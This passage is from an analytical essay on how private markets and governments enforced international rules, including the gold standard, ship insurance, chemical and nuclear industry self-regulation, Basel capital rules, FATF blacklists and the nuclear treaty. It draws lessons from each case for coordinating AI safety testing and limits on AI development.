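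A vague rule lowers p, because a careless firm can claim to be following it. If outsiders cannot check at all, customers pay careful and careless firms the same price, so firms earn nothing extra by being careful. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after used cars whose defects only the seller knows about.

The hardest requirement for safety rules to meet is usually that the counterparty would lose from a breach. Airline passengers want a safe plane because they are on it, but most customers of a chemical plant live nowhere near its fumes and may be glad of the lower price if it skimps on filters. Courts can change this by making the plant compensate its neighbours. The plant, and in turn its insurer, then bears the loss, so the insurer has a reason to ask about the filters.

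Even a firm that loses customers may be able to replace them. This is a particular weakness of market discipline across borders, because an insurer can turn away a foreign customer without a treaty, but the customer is equally free to find another insurer.

### Who kept countries on the gold standard?

A government on the gold standard promised to exchange its paper money for a fixed amount of gold. When two governments did this, the exchange rate between their currencies was fixed. Britain officially adopted the standard in 1821 and was almost the only country on it for half a century. Then, starting with Germany in 1871, nearly all the countries that had used both gold and silver switched to gold.

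Gallarotti argues in *The Anatomy of an International Monetary Regime* that neither the British state nor the Bank of England led or managed this system, and that cooperation between governments or central banks was not a main reason for its stability. He attributes that stability to a decentralised process that included industrialisation, the status of gold and domestic politics. Bordo and Redish similarly describe fixed exchange rates as almost a by-product of governments designing money for use at home.

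The timing gives this account some support. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, notes that the price of silver in sterling stayed within two percentage points of its 1814 level until 1870. It then fell by 15 percent between 1871 and 1881, and by 25 percent by 1891. Countries that kept coining silver risked rapid inflation, and gold was the only alternative governments considered respectable. Governments also wanted foreign capital, much of it British, and British investors judged a currency by its stability against sterling. *A New World Order*, a statistical study of when countries adopted gold, finds that they did so sooner if trade with other gold countries made up a large share of their economy, so each new member gave its trading partners another reason to join.

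Private investors could penalise a country for leaving the gold standard because the rule was simple, anyone holding a banknote could ask for gold, and foreigners holding assets in the currency would lose money if it fell. But compliance was harder to observe than this suggests. *Taming the Global Financial Cycle* finds that central banks in poorer member countries restricted the conversion of money into gold when they were losing reserves, without officially leaving the standard. Even the French central bank sometimes charged a premium for gold. Investors seem to have tolerated some departures from the official rule.

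The opposing view is that Britain ran the system. By one estimate, traders settled 60 percent of world trade through sterling bills, short-term debts payable in London. When the Bank of England raised its interest rate, money flowed to London from abroad, and other central banks had to adjust. John Maynard Keynes wrote that the Bank could almost have called itself "the conductor of the international orchestra". Eichengreen accepts that its influence was unusual, but thinks the Bank mattered mainly because it gave other central banks a common policy to follow. He also cites Kindleberger's point that in the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907 the Bank would have been a borrower of last resort rather than a lender. The obvious lender was Paris, which counts against the view that the system had a single leader.

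Eichengreen's model also gives a reason to doubt that a dominant country would punish others for leaving the gold standard. In the model, a country that devalues its currency wins business from its partner, but each devaluation damages the monetary system, and countries bear the damage in proportion to their size. Suppose that devaluing gains a country 4 and does damage of 10. If two countries are equal in size, each bears 5 of the damage, so neither wants to devalue. If one is only a fifth of the world economy, it bears 2 and comes out 2 ahead. Its large partner doesn't retaliate, because devaluing in return would win back the lost 4 but add 8 to the damage it bears. It would do better to pay the small country a little more than 2 to stay. Small countries may depend more on trade, in which case they would lose more by leaving than the model assumes. Still, fear of British retaliation probably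 wasn't what kept them on gold.

Scholars still dispute how the system began. Reti, in *Silver and Gold*, argues that it grew out of years of negotiation, including an 1867 conference at which delegates of 20 states agreed to adopt gold as soon as possible. *An Essay of the Emergence of the International Gold Standard, 1870-80* finds that none of the usual explanations, including Gallarotti's, holds up well under scrutiny. The claim that nobody managed the system from day to day is better supported than any particular account of its origins.

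Before 1914, staying on gold was relatively easy for the richer countries. Governments put the exchange rate ahead of employment, and few people pressed them to do otherwise. Crises mostly hit countries outside Europe and North America, which could not draw money back by raising interest rates. After the First World War, voters cared more about jobs, which made staying on gold harder. When Britain left gold in 1931, about two dozen other countries soon chose to devalue. Investors could still sell a currency they distrusted, but these governments now considered staying on gold worse.

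Like the gold standard, shared AI testing methods become more useful as more countries adopt them. The gold standard is therefore a better precedent for these methods than for limits on development.

### Why does a shipowner obey an insurer?

Hull insurers commonly require a ship to be certified by a classification society, so an owner who registers a ship in a country with lax inspectors still has to satisfy a private inspector. A classification society publishes technical rules for ships and surveys each vessel during construction and at regular intervals afterwards. It can withdraw its certificate, known as "class", if the owner neglects repairs. The first such society, Lloyd's Register, began in 1760 at Lloyd's coffee house in London, where marine insurers met. Customers formed it to record the condition of ships, which merchants in other ports could not easily inspect.

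Hull insurance covers damage to the ship itself. Owners insure against harm to others, such as injured sailors or a polluted coast, mostly through mutual insurers called protection and indemnity clubs. A club's members pay one another's claims, so each has a reason to want dangerous ships repaired or expelled. The leading clubs insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share the largest claims, so an owner they reject has few good alternatives.

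But a club has a financial reason to worry about oil on a beach only if the shipowner must pay for the damage, and governments had to make shipowners liable. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, governments negotiated a convention, signed in 1969, that makes tanker owners liable for oil pollution even without proof of fault. It also requires owners of larger tankers to carry insurance, and member states must apply that requirement to foreign tankers entering their ports. This gave the clubs a reason to police a risk that had previously fallen largely on coastal residents.

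Private inspection also has a conflict of interest, since the shipowner chooses and pays the classification society. The tanker *Erika* had a valid certificate from the Italian society RINA when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted the French coast. The European Union responded with stricter rules for classification societies, and French courts later convicted RINA over the spill. Under an agreement reached in Paris in 1982, European governments also inspect foreign ships in their ports and can detain unsafe ones.

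The clubs lose much of their power when shipowners can do without them. Since 2022, many tankers have carried Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions without cover from the leading clubs, because some buyers and ports accept other insurance. Governments, not the clubs, imposed these sanctions, but an owner could use the same insurers and ports to evade a safety rule.

### What happened when an industry policed itself without penalties?

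In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the entire chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government consider untrustworthy or unsafe.

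The American chemical industry's trade association created its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code listed over 100 management practices but set no emission levels. For example, it required "ongoing reduction" of waste but didn't specify an amount. Companies assessed themselves once a year, and nobody else had to check. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because antitrust law restricts how competitors may punish one another.

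In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether self-regulation could work without formal penalties. Critics expected polluters to join to improve their reputations and then do little. Supporters thought that embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new habits and shared technical advice might improve members' conduct.

King and Lenox used emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

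Larger firms, better-known firms, and firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on the study's scale, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. In a separate comparison of total emissions, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while the members' rate rose by only about 2.

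This is weak evidence that the programme made members worse. Controlling for fixed differences between firms made the gap statistically insignificant, though that test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, or already made the easy cuts. The main models explain only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in improvement. But the study found no sign that membership sped up improvement. Because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, a chemical company could easily have cited its own progress as proof that the code worked.

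Responsible Care met almost none of the requirements for market discipline. Its rules were too vague to show who was breaking them, and outsiders couldn't check the self-assessments. King and Lenox suggest that membership could even protect careless firms, which could say after an accident that they had followed accepted practice. The damage to reputation was also shared. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the industry as a whole often bears the consequences when self-regulation fails. A small company bears little of that harm, so it has little reason to maintain its filters for the industry's sake. Large companies such as DuPont, whose reputations are worth more, may support a code even if smaller ones free-ride, much as a state that receives a large share of a public good's benefits may pay for it alone.

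By October 2002 the industry had added a compulsory security programme with outside verification to Responsible Care, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, citing a federal report, that his research with Lenox had directly helped to improve Responsible Care. The programme's strictness still varied between countries. *Voluntary Codes* notes that many national chemical associations did not require their members to take part, so a foreign buyer could not assume that the name meant the same thing everywhere.

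### Why did the nuclear operators do better?

American nuclear operators also shared a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, they had reason to fear that another accident anywhere in the country would turn the public and government against all of them. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to review each operator. King and Lenox report that the political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO called *Hostages of Each Other*, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

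Rees pointed to several differences from the chemical industry. There were fewer operators, so each had fewer others to watch and a larger stake in the result. Regulation also limited competition between them, which made it harder for a careless operator to take a careful one's customers. And INPO could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that oversees the plants. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of an operator, and the commission could then carry out its own inspection. In one case it ordered a shutdown. The operators' mutual insurer also considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so a poor rating carried a financial penalty.

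It is hard to say which difference mattered most, and Rees had no operators outside INPO to compare with its members, whereas King and Lenox had such a comparison group for the chemical firms. The regulator is still a likely explanation, because it meant that an operator that ignored a bad review from its peers risked losing the income from its own plant, even if it cared little about the industry's reputation.

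INPO's nuclear plants were all in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close any of them, so INPO is not direct evidence about enforcement across borders. An international version would require a comparable regulator in each country, or some other penalty that operators feared and that applied across borders.

### When has private enforcement worked?

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can investigate a firm and have no stake in protecting it. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, in which King reviews later research, says that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, often use third parties to check compliance, and have a way to revise their rules. Tuck's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports King's view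 that researchers still know too little about how self-regulation lasts. Four cases cannot settle that question, but they differ in what governments contributed.

| Case | Who could penalise a breach | What governments supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard | Investors and holders of the currency | The monetary laws of each member, but no enforcement abroad |
| Shipping | Insurers, classification societies and cargo owners | Liability, compulsory insurance for larger tankers, and port inspections |
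| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | In practice, hardly anyone | Public emissions data, but no penalty linked to the code |
| INPO | Other operators and their insurer | A regulator that could inspect and close a plant |

Investors needed the least help from governments under the gold standard, because broken promises hurt them directly and they could withdraw their money. In shipping and nuclear power, much of the danger fell on people who were not customers, and governments had to hold the firms responsible for it. Responsible Care shows that public information alone may not be enough. The government published each factory's emissions, yet firms that joined the code did not improve faster than other firms.

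None of the cases shows private parties, without government help, forcing firms to accept a large cost for the sake of strangers. Private enforcement worked best where the rule was clear, independent inspectors could check compliance, and offenders had few other places to do business. Complying also had to be less damaging than losing business, which was true of the gold standard only until governments began to give more weight to unemployment.

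But the government that helps need not be a leading state. A tanker owner faces the liability law and port inspectors of every country on the route, and no single country has to pay for the whole system. A coastal state that wants cleaner beaches gains from inspecting the ships that call at its own ports, even if other states are lax. Private insurers then apply much the same standards from one voyage to the next. Shipping therefore falls between the two accounts, since many governments make firms answerable for harm and private companies do most of the checking. This arrangement depends on ships having to enter ports, where a government can stop them.

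## What made bank-capital and money-laundering rules spread?

Most large banks have to do business in New York or London, which has helped two sets of banking rules spread around the world since the 1980s. The Basel Accords set how large a loss a bank must be able to absorb. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets rules against money laundering, or disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. Neither FATF nor the Basel Committee, which writes the accords, can fine or close a bank. The United States pushed hard for both sets of rules, but many scholars give banks and investors much of the credit for spreading them.

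### From a failed bank to the 8 percent rule

In June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it Deutschmarks that day but never received the dollars they were owed in New York, where business had just begun. Later that year the central banks of the Group of Ten (G10), the main industrial countries, set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in Switzerland.

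The shock did not quickly produce a remedy. In *Forgotten and remembered nightmares*, Schenk (2026) asks why this kind of risk took so long to reduce when bankers and officials remembered Herstatt so well. Banks could not overcome the technical and legal obstacles on their own, and central banks struggled to coordinate.

The push for a common capital rule came from American politics. In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its debts, and other countries that had borrowed from American banks soon followed. Congress agreed to give the International Monetary Fund (IMF) more money to deal with the crisis, but demanded that American banks hold more capital. The banks objected that they were already losing business to foreign banks, particularly Japanese ones, which faced looser rules. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Congress responded by linking higher requirements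 at home to an international agreement. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, instead traces the American initiative to the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among American mortgage lenders.

A simplified balance sheet shows what the banks were arguing about.

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and bonds | 100 | Deposits and other debts | 92 |
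| | | Capital | 8 |

Capital is mainly the shareholders' own money, which the bank does not have to pay back. If a bank has 8 in capital and borrowers default on 5, capital falls to 3 and the depositors are safe. If they default on 10, the capital is gone and the bank's creditors are short by 2. Many of those creditors are other banks, often abroad, so weak banks in one country can bring down banks in another. Between 1983 and 1997, claims on other banks averaged about 58 percent of total assets in the countries that reported to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee.

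Capital requirements also affect competition. If the bank makes a profit of 1, its shareholders earn 12.5 percent on their 8 of capital. A rival that needs only 4 of capital for the same loans can give its shareholders the same return with a profit of 0.5, ignoring interest on the extra 4 it borrows. It can use the difference to offer cheaper loans. A government that raises its own requirement makes its banking system safer, but its banks may lose business to banks in countries that don't.

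In January 1987 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed on a common definition of capital and a method for calculating how much each bank needed. The method gave each type of asset a risk weight. In the version that the G10 later adopted, loans to businesses counted in full, most home mortgages counted for half, and the bonds of rich countries' governments did not count. A bank with 40 in business loans, 40 in mortgages and 20 in such bonds would have risk-weighted assets of 40 + 20 + 0 = 60. An 8 percent requirement means it would need 4.8 in capital.

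Japan was the main obstacle to common bank-capital rules. Its banks had captured more than a third of international lending, and its regulators had little reason to give up the advantage. The United States openly threatened to withdraw the licences of Japanese banks (*Platform Responsibility Reforms* (2025)). Japanese banks needed the American and European markets more than Western banks needed the Japanese one, so Japan gave in. It did win a concession that let banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards part of their capital, which helped Japanese banks because they held a lot of shares. The G10 central bankers adopted the guidelines in December 1987 and completed the accord in 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to reach the 8 percent minimum, and by the end of 1993 the G10's international banks had exceeded it, often by a wide margin.

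### Did the accord help everyone, or mainly American banks?

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein attributed the accord to leadership by powerful states, combined with market forces and a shared understanding of the danger. Regulators agreed that thinly capitalised banks put their financial systems at risk, and the United States and Britain had the market power to turn that concern into a rule. The regulators also knew one another from more than a decade of committee work, which had already produced an agreement on who should supervise banks with branches abroad.

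Shared concern helps to explain why the countries wanted a rule, but not why they chose one that suited the United States and Britain. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, doubt that the purpose of the rule was joint gains. They argue that politicians sometimes propose international institutions to solve a problem at home, and design them to take wealth from foreigners. American politicians wanted safer banks without making them less competitive, and an international rule would impose the same burden on their Japanese rivals.

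On this account, the agreement between Washington and London mattered because it took away Japan's option of keeping the status quo. Suppose Japan gains 5 from the status quo, 3 from a common rule and nothing if its banks lose access to the two main financial centres. It would refuse the common rule if it could keep the 5, but it accepts the 3 when the only alternative is exclusion. Japan has signed voluntarily, in a sense, but is worse off than before anyone proposed the rule.

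*Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) finds from share prices that shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63 percent from the accord, while the effect on shareholders elsewhere was not significant. It concludes that the accord did not remove the Japanese banks' pricing advantage. American politicians may still have intended to remove that advantage, but the findings make it hard to describe the accord as a successful transfer of wealth from Japan to the United States.

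There is stronger evidence that the United States applied pressure than there is for what the pressure achieved. Without the threat to their licences, Japanese banks would probably have kept the looser rules for longer. The United States used market access as leverage by threatening to close its market to firms that did not meet its standard. This worked on an ally whose banks had a lot to lose and could still compete after making the change.

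### Why did more than 100 countries copy it?

Countries outside the G10 had no obligation to follow the Basel accord. Yet by 1994 all 129 countries in a BIS survey had some kind of capital requirement, and 92 percent reported a risk-weighted method like the accord's. Simmons acknowledges that these figures may be exaggerated, but they still indicate how many governments wanted to appear to meet the standard.

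Simmons thinks market pressure was the main reason bank-capital rules spread. A bank that deals with a foreign bank cannot inspect all of the foreign bank's loans, so it looks for a sign that the foreign bank can repay. Once the leading financial centres had agreed on a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, a bank below that level looked risky. The governor of Australia's central bank said in 1995 that countries outside the group felt considerable market pressure to follow, because otherwise their banks "risk being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions". A bank asks about another bank's capital to protect its own money, so the capital rule meets the requirement for market discipline that safety rules most often fail.

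International organisations also helped the rules spread. The BIS ran conferences and training courses for regulators. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, governments that sought help from the IMF put Basel's ratios into their recovery plans. Indonesia began to phase in the 8 percent ratio even though rebuilding its banks' capital to that level would cost nearly 15 percent of its national income. Simmons considers the market more important than the IMF, but their influence is hard to separate when a government has run out of money and wants to reassure both its official lenders and private investors.

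The market explanation is weakest for poor countries. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), which draws on evidence from eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, points out that banks in poor countries tend to be small and operate domestically. These banks have few foreign partners, and the latest standards may not suit their problems. Many regulators in these countries are adopting the standards anyway. The IMF and the World Bank regularly check countries against the Basel rules, so regulators have a reason to adopt them even if no foreign bank would notice.

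Adopting the rules did not necessarily keep banks safe. Basel II, the committee's 2004 revision, allowed large banks to estimate some risks with their own models. The bank with 40 in business loans, 40 in mortgages and 20 in government bonds has risk-weighted assets of 60 when mortgages have a weight of 50 percent. If its own model lowers that weight to 15 percent, its risk-weighted assets fall to 46, and the capital it needs falls from 4.8 to 3.68. It can then hold less capital against the same mortgages and still report a ratio of 8 percent. According to *Platform Responsibility Reforms*, this kind of flexibility is widely recognised as a key reason why banks were so fragile in the 2008 financial crisis.

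Governments also departed from the rules. GlobalCapital's *Nationalist bank regulation from the US is the rule, not the exception*, an opinion piece from Donald Trump's first term as president, argues that the United States never properly implemented Basel II. The European Union let banks hold 25 percent less capital against loans to small businesses, which was one reason the committee rated it "materially non-compliant". Such ratings can embarrass members, but the committee cannot punish them. Committee members have complied more uniformly with Basel III, the version that followed the 2008 crisis, though still not completely.

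### When do other countries copy the leader?

Simmons wanted to explain why some financial rules spread easily while others needed threats. In her framework, a dominant financial centre, meaning the United States, often acting with Britain, changes a rule for domestic reasons. Its market is so large that it would rather try to change other countries' rules than give up its own. The outcome then depends on whether other countries gain by copying the new rule, and on how much harm the centre suffers if they don't.

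| Do others gain by copying? | Is the centre badly harmed if they don't? | What Simmons expects | Her example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Markets spread the rule, while an international body gives information and technical help | Bank capital |
| No | Yes | The centre applies political pressure, often through an international body that monitors and punishes | Money laundering |
| Yes | No | Markets spread the rule, and international bodies add little | Accounting standards for companies that sell shares to the public |
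| No | No | Rules stay different, and international bodies are weak | Sharing information to prosecute securities fraud |

Accounting standards show how little a leading state may need to do. A foreign company that wanted to list its shares in New York had to present its accounts under American rules. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz listed there, its 1993 profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion under those rules. Many European companies adopted American or similar standards to gain access to American investors. The United States suffered little from bad accounting abroad, so it had no reason to build a strong international body to improve other countries' standards.

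Information sharing fits the framework less well, as Simmons admits. Regulators disliked handing over confidential information about their own firms, so she expected little agreement, but American regulators had made more than ninety bilateral agreements and similar arrangements by the end of 1997. She concludes that she had probably underestimated the harm to the United States when foreign regulators refused to help with fraud cases. Bilateral deals were also an easy remedy, because each covered one partner and either side could stop helping if the other did.

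Bilateral deals don't work when the harmful business can easily move. Suppose ten small countries each earn 10 a year from secret bank accounts, and the United States persuades eight of them to stop. If the money moves to the remaining two, they earn 50 each, and each would lose five times as much as before by agreeing to stop. Simmons expects the dominant centre to turn to a broad international body in such cases, because it needs to monitor many countries and coordinate punishments.

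Simmons's framework revises hegemonic stability theory by showing that a leading state doesn't have to pay for a common rule or threaten anyone if its first move makes copying profitable. Other countries may still wish it had never moved, so Simmons rejects the idea that such cooperation always makes everyone better off.

The main weakness of Simmons's framework is that the harm is hard to measure beforehand, as she acknowledges. If researchers judge the harm by how hard the United States pushed, no case could contradict the framework. Her classification of bank capital is also open to question, because the threat to Japanese licences looks more like what she describes for money laundering. Her account explains why other countries later copied the accord better than it explains why Japan accepted it.

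### Do banks enforce the money-laundering blacklist?

In 1986 the United States was the only country that treated money laundering as a crime. Other countries had good reasons not to copy it, because strict reporting rules impose costs on banks and drive away customers who value secrecy, criminal or not. Bankers in Liechtenstein said that even mild rules would "pose a direct threat to Liechtenstein's basic competitiveness". Unlike a high capital ratio, a strict money-laundering law does little to reassure the people a bank wants to do business with.

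The United States first tried to use its market power directly. A 1988 law told the Treasury to negotiate agreements under which foreign banks would record cash deposits above $10,000 and help with American drug investigations. The president could cut off banks that refused from the American payment-clearing system. The plan achieved very little, and it shows that even a dominant state may find its strongest threat too damaging to carry out. The Treasury itself opposed the plan, and officials feared that foreign governments would retaliate against American banks or that foreign banks would build a rival system.

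In 1989 the United States and other rich countries created FATF, which issued forty recommendations the following year. At first FATF relied on members reviewing one another's laws. Turkey, for several years the only member that had not made money laundering a crime, changed its laws under this pressure. FATF also put pressure on countries outside the group. In 1996 it publicly attacked a Seychelles law that promised immunity from prosecution to anyone who invested more than $10 million in approved schemes.

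Since 2000 FATF has also published lists of countries with weak rules. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* describes the current system, which has a grey list of countries that have promised to fix their problems under increased monitoring and a blacklist of countries that have not done enough and are not cooperating. FATF has called for full countermeasures against very few countries, chiefly Iran and North Korea.

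The lists may work through banks. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors treat a listing as a sign that a country is risky. She finds that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, which made it more costly to keep weak laws. She also finds that the lists significantly increased the number of countries that made terrorist financing a crime. Payment records offer some support, since countries received up to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments after being added to the grey list.

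The pressure on countries listed for weak money-laundering controls is a mixture of state power and market discipline. Governments decide which countries go on the lists and require their banks to take extra care with customers from those countries. A bank that leaves a listed country may be worried about losing money there, about its own regulator, or both.

The financial harm from being listed is disputed. In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) repeated the test with more complete data on the lists and no longer found an effect on cross-border bank liabilities, roughly what a country's banks owe abroad. Listing is also not associated with a significant fall in portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks often have better information than the lists provide. They buy risk profiles of individual customers from specialist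 companies, and they have to consult dozens of other official lists, some of which conflict. The number of payments to a country can also fall without much change in their total value, so the payment records do not settle the dispute.

But a government that fears the list may change its laws even if the list does no harm. Suppose passing a law costs a government 2, and enforcing it would cost another 8 in lost banking business. The government believes a listing would cost it 5, although the true figure is 1. If passing the law is enough to stay off the list, the government will pass it but not enforce it, because doing both would cost 10, which is more than the 5 it fears losing.

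Nershi (2024) reports in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96 percent of countries comply, or largely comply, with the FATF recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, revealed that banks and law firms around the world had routinely broken the rules. Field experiments also show that banks often fail to screen customers properly, and wealthy countries were among the worst performers. FATF examines each country only about once every ten years, so a government can neglect a law for years after passing it.

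Morse's finding about new laws could therefore be right even if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right about the money. Countries adopted the laws because they feared how markets would react, but that fear did much less to make banks follow them.

### What happens when the United States loses interest?

Keohane argued that a regime can outlast the power of the state that created it, because a regime is easier to maintain than to build. The Basel bank-capital rules are now a test of whether a regime can also survive a decline in that state's support. The United States still dominates international finance, but its regulators have become less willing to support the rules.

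Davies (2025), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England and former chairman of the British bank NatWest, describes the change as of November 2025 in *The Basel Consensus Is Cracking*. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, planned to cut supervisory staff by 30 percent, sharply reduce enforcement and exempt many small local banks from the Basel framework. Stephen Miran, another member of its board, questioned the extra capital that the world's largest banks must hold. Bowman's predecessor, Michael Barr, warned that earlier periods of calm had also led to weaker supervision, with "dire consequences".

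The regime had not collapsed. All members of the Basel Committee, including the Americans, had recently backed a statement calling for countries to implement Basel III "in full and consistently". Davies thought it impossible to say whether the new American rules would be incompatible with Basel III. Regulators are good at describing departures from a standard as minor variations, so a formal exit may never happen even if the common rule becomes much weaker.

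The earlier history makes the test less clear. If GlobalCapital is right that the United States had long ignored parts of Basel, the regime had already lasted without full American compliance. But American banks were still constrained during that time, often more by the Federal Reserve's own stress tests than by the Basel ratios, so other countries could keep their standards without giving American banks a large advantage. A real cut in American capital requirements would be a harder test.

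Such a cut could also spread under Simmons's framework, which covers deregulation by the dominant centre as well as stricter rules. If American banks could lend more cheaply with less capital, foreign governments would come under pressure to let their own banks do the same. Britain has already told its regulators to consider growth and competitiveness, and a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, suggested that bank regulation might be holding back the European economy. Both also have domestic causes, so they are weak evidence that other countries are following Washington.

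The other members have some leverage over the United States. Klaas Knot, while head of the Financial Stability Board, another international body of regulators, warned that if Basel III unravelled, countries might stop treating one another's rules as equivalent. American banks could then lose their easy access to foreign markets. If that threat keeps American requirements close to the common standard, the other members will have maintained the regime without a willing leading state. If the other members lower their own standards instead, Basel will have depended on American support more than Keohane's argument implies.

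### How far do the lessons apply to AI?

*Platform Responsibility Reforms* draws several lessons from Basel for regulating internet companies. Bank regulators already had a committee in which to negotiate, and the two dominant markets agreed with each other before they approached the rest. The first accord was about 30 pages long and left countries room to adapt it, though later versions ran to hundreds of pages. Internet regulators have no single committee like this, and the two largest markets, the United States and the European Union, disagree about how strictly to treat harmful content. If they stay divided, a common rule is probably impossible.

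Writers who have studied Basel as a model for AI standards draw similar lessons and add some warnings. Basel took years of consultation, so a similar process would be a poor way to slow AI development soon. It also followed several banking crises that convinced regulators of the danger. The AI break-ins of 2026 may convince AI regulators too, but developers and governments would still have to agree on what went wrong. AI rules also have to deal with deliberate misuse, which capital ratios were never meant to do.

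Shared testing methods are the closest match. If large customers treated a safety test as a sign of a reliable model, developers in other countries would have a reason to use it, much as foreign banks had a reason to report a Basel ratio. However, a bank can lose its own money by lending to a weak bank, whereas a company that buys a cheap, capable AI model may lose nothing if it helps someone else attack a hospital. Customers will therefore ask for tests of the failures that would hurt them, but may not ask for tests of failures that would hurt only other people.

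AI also has no accepted equivalent of the 8 percent ratio. Accountants can check a bank's capital, even if they argue about the risk weights, but researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. The experience of Basel II suggests that if developers can choose how to measure their own risk, they can meet a common standard on paper without making their models safer.

Countries that cannot agree on one rule can instead use mutual recognition, in which each accepts the other's rules as good enough. American and European regulators used it to settle a dispute over derivatives, financial contracts whose value depends on other assets. Two governments could similarly accept each other's AI safety tests, so that a developer would need to pass only one. This would save money, but each government would have to trust the other's inspectors. If one country's test is weaker,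 models that pass it can enter the other country without meeting the stricter standard.

Agreed limits on AI development look more like the money-laundering rules. A country that refuses to join gains while the others hold back, and the whole world may bear the harm. Simmons's framework therefore predicts political pressure, monitoring and punishment, with little help from the market. FATF used all three to some degree, and it got nearly every government to pass a law. If governments treated a limit on AI training the same way, most countries would have it in law, but their developers would go on training despite it.

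## What held the nuclear and ozone agreements together?

Unlike the money-laundering rules, the nuclear and ozone agreements got most countries to give up something valuable in practice as well as on paper. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. Every member of the United Nations has joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and factories have almost stopped making the chemicals it first targeted. Governments upheld the nuclear agreement mainly with military and political pressure, and the ozone agreement mainly with trade rules and money.

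### What did countries promise in the nuclear treaty?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Club* describes the treaty as closing the official club to new entrants as of New Year's Day 1967. All other parties to the treaty promise never to acquire such weapons. In return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that have it, and the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament.

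Historians question whether this exchange is the reason the treaty works, though diplomats often present it that way. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *Forum, No. 8*, discuss research showing that the United States conceded little by promising to share civilian technology, because it was already sharing it where that suited its interests. It is also unclear whether either superpower took the promise of disarmament very seriously.

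Countries without nuclear weapons had another reason to join. Two hostile neighbours may both prefer a region where neither has the bomb to one where both do, but neither wants to be the only one without it. Each will hold back only if it is fairly sure that the other is doing the same.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provide some of that assurance. Each country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material. The inspectors compare the country's records with their own measurements, and they use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing. In the earlier example of two states that each cooperate only while the other does, quick detection made cheating much less attractive.

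Nuclear inspectors mostly checked what a country had declared, which left a serious gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large secret nuclear programme. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it.

Inspectors cannot punish violators. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* describes how inspectors exposed North Korea's violations, which made United Nations action and a 1994 agreement with the United States possible. The inspectors could not stop North Korea from leaving the treaty and building a bomb. Kaplow (2015) notes that the regime lacks formal enforcement measures, so each state nearly always decides for itself whether to punish a violator.

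Exporters of nuclear equipment added their own controls after 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters began meeting in London the following year and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that without such a cartel, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder. A buyer can then play them off against one another until one agrees to sell with few conditions.

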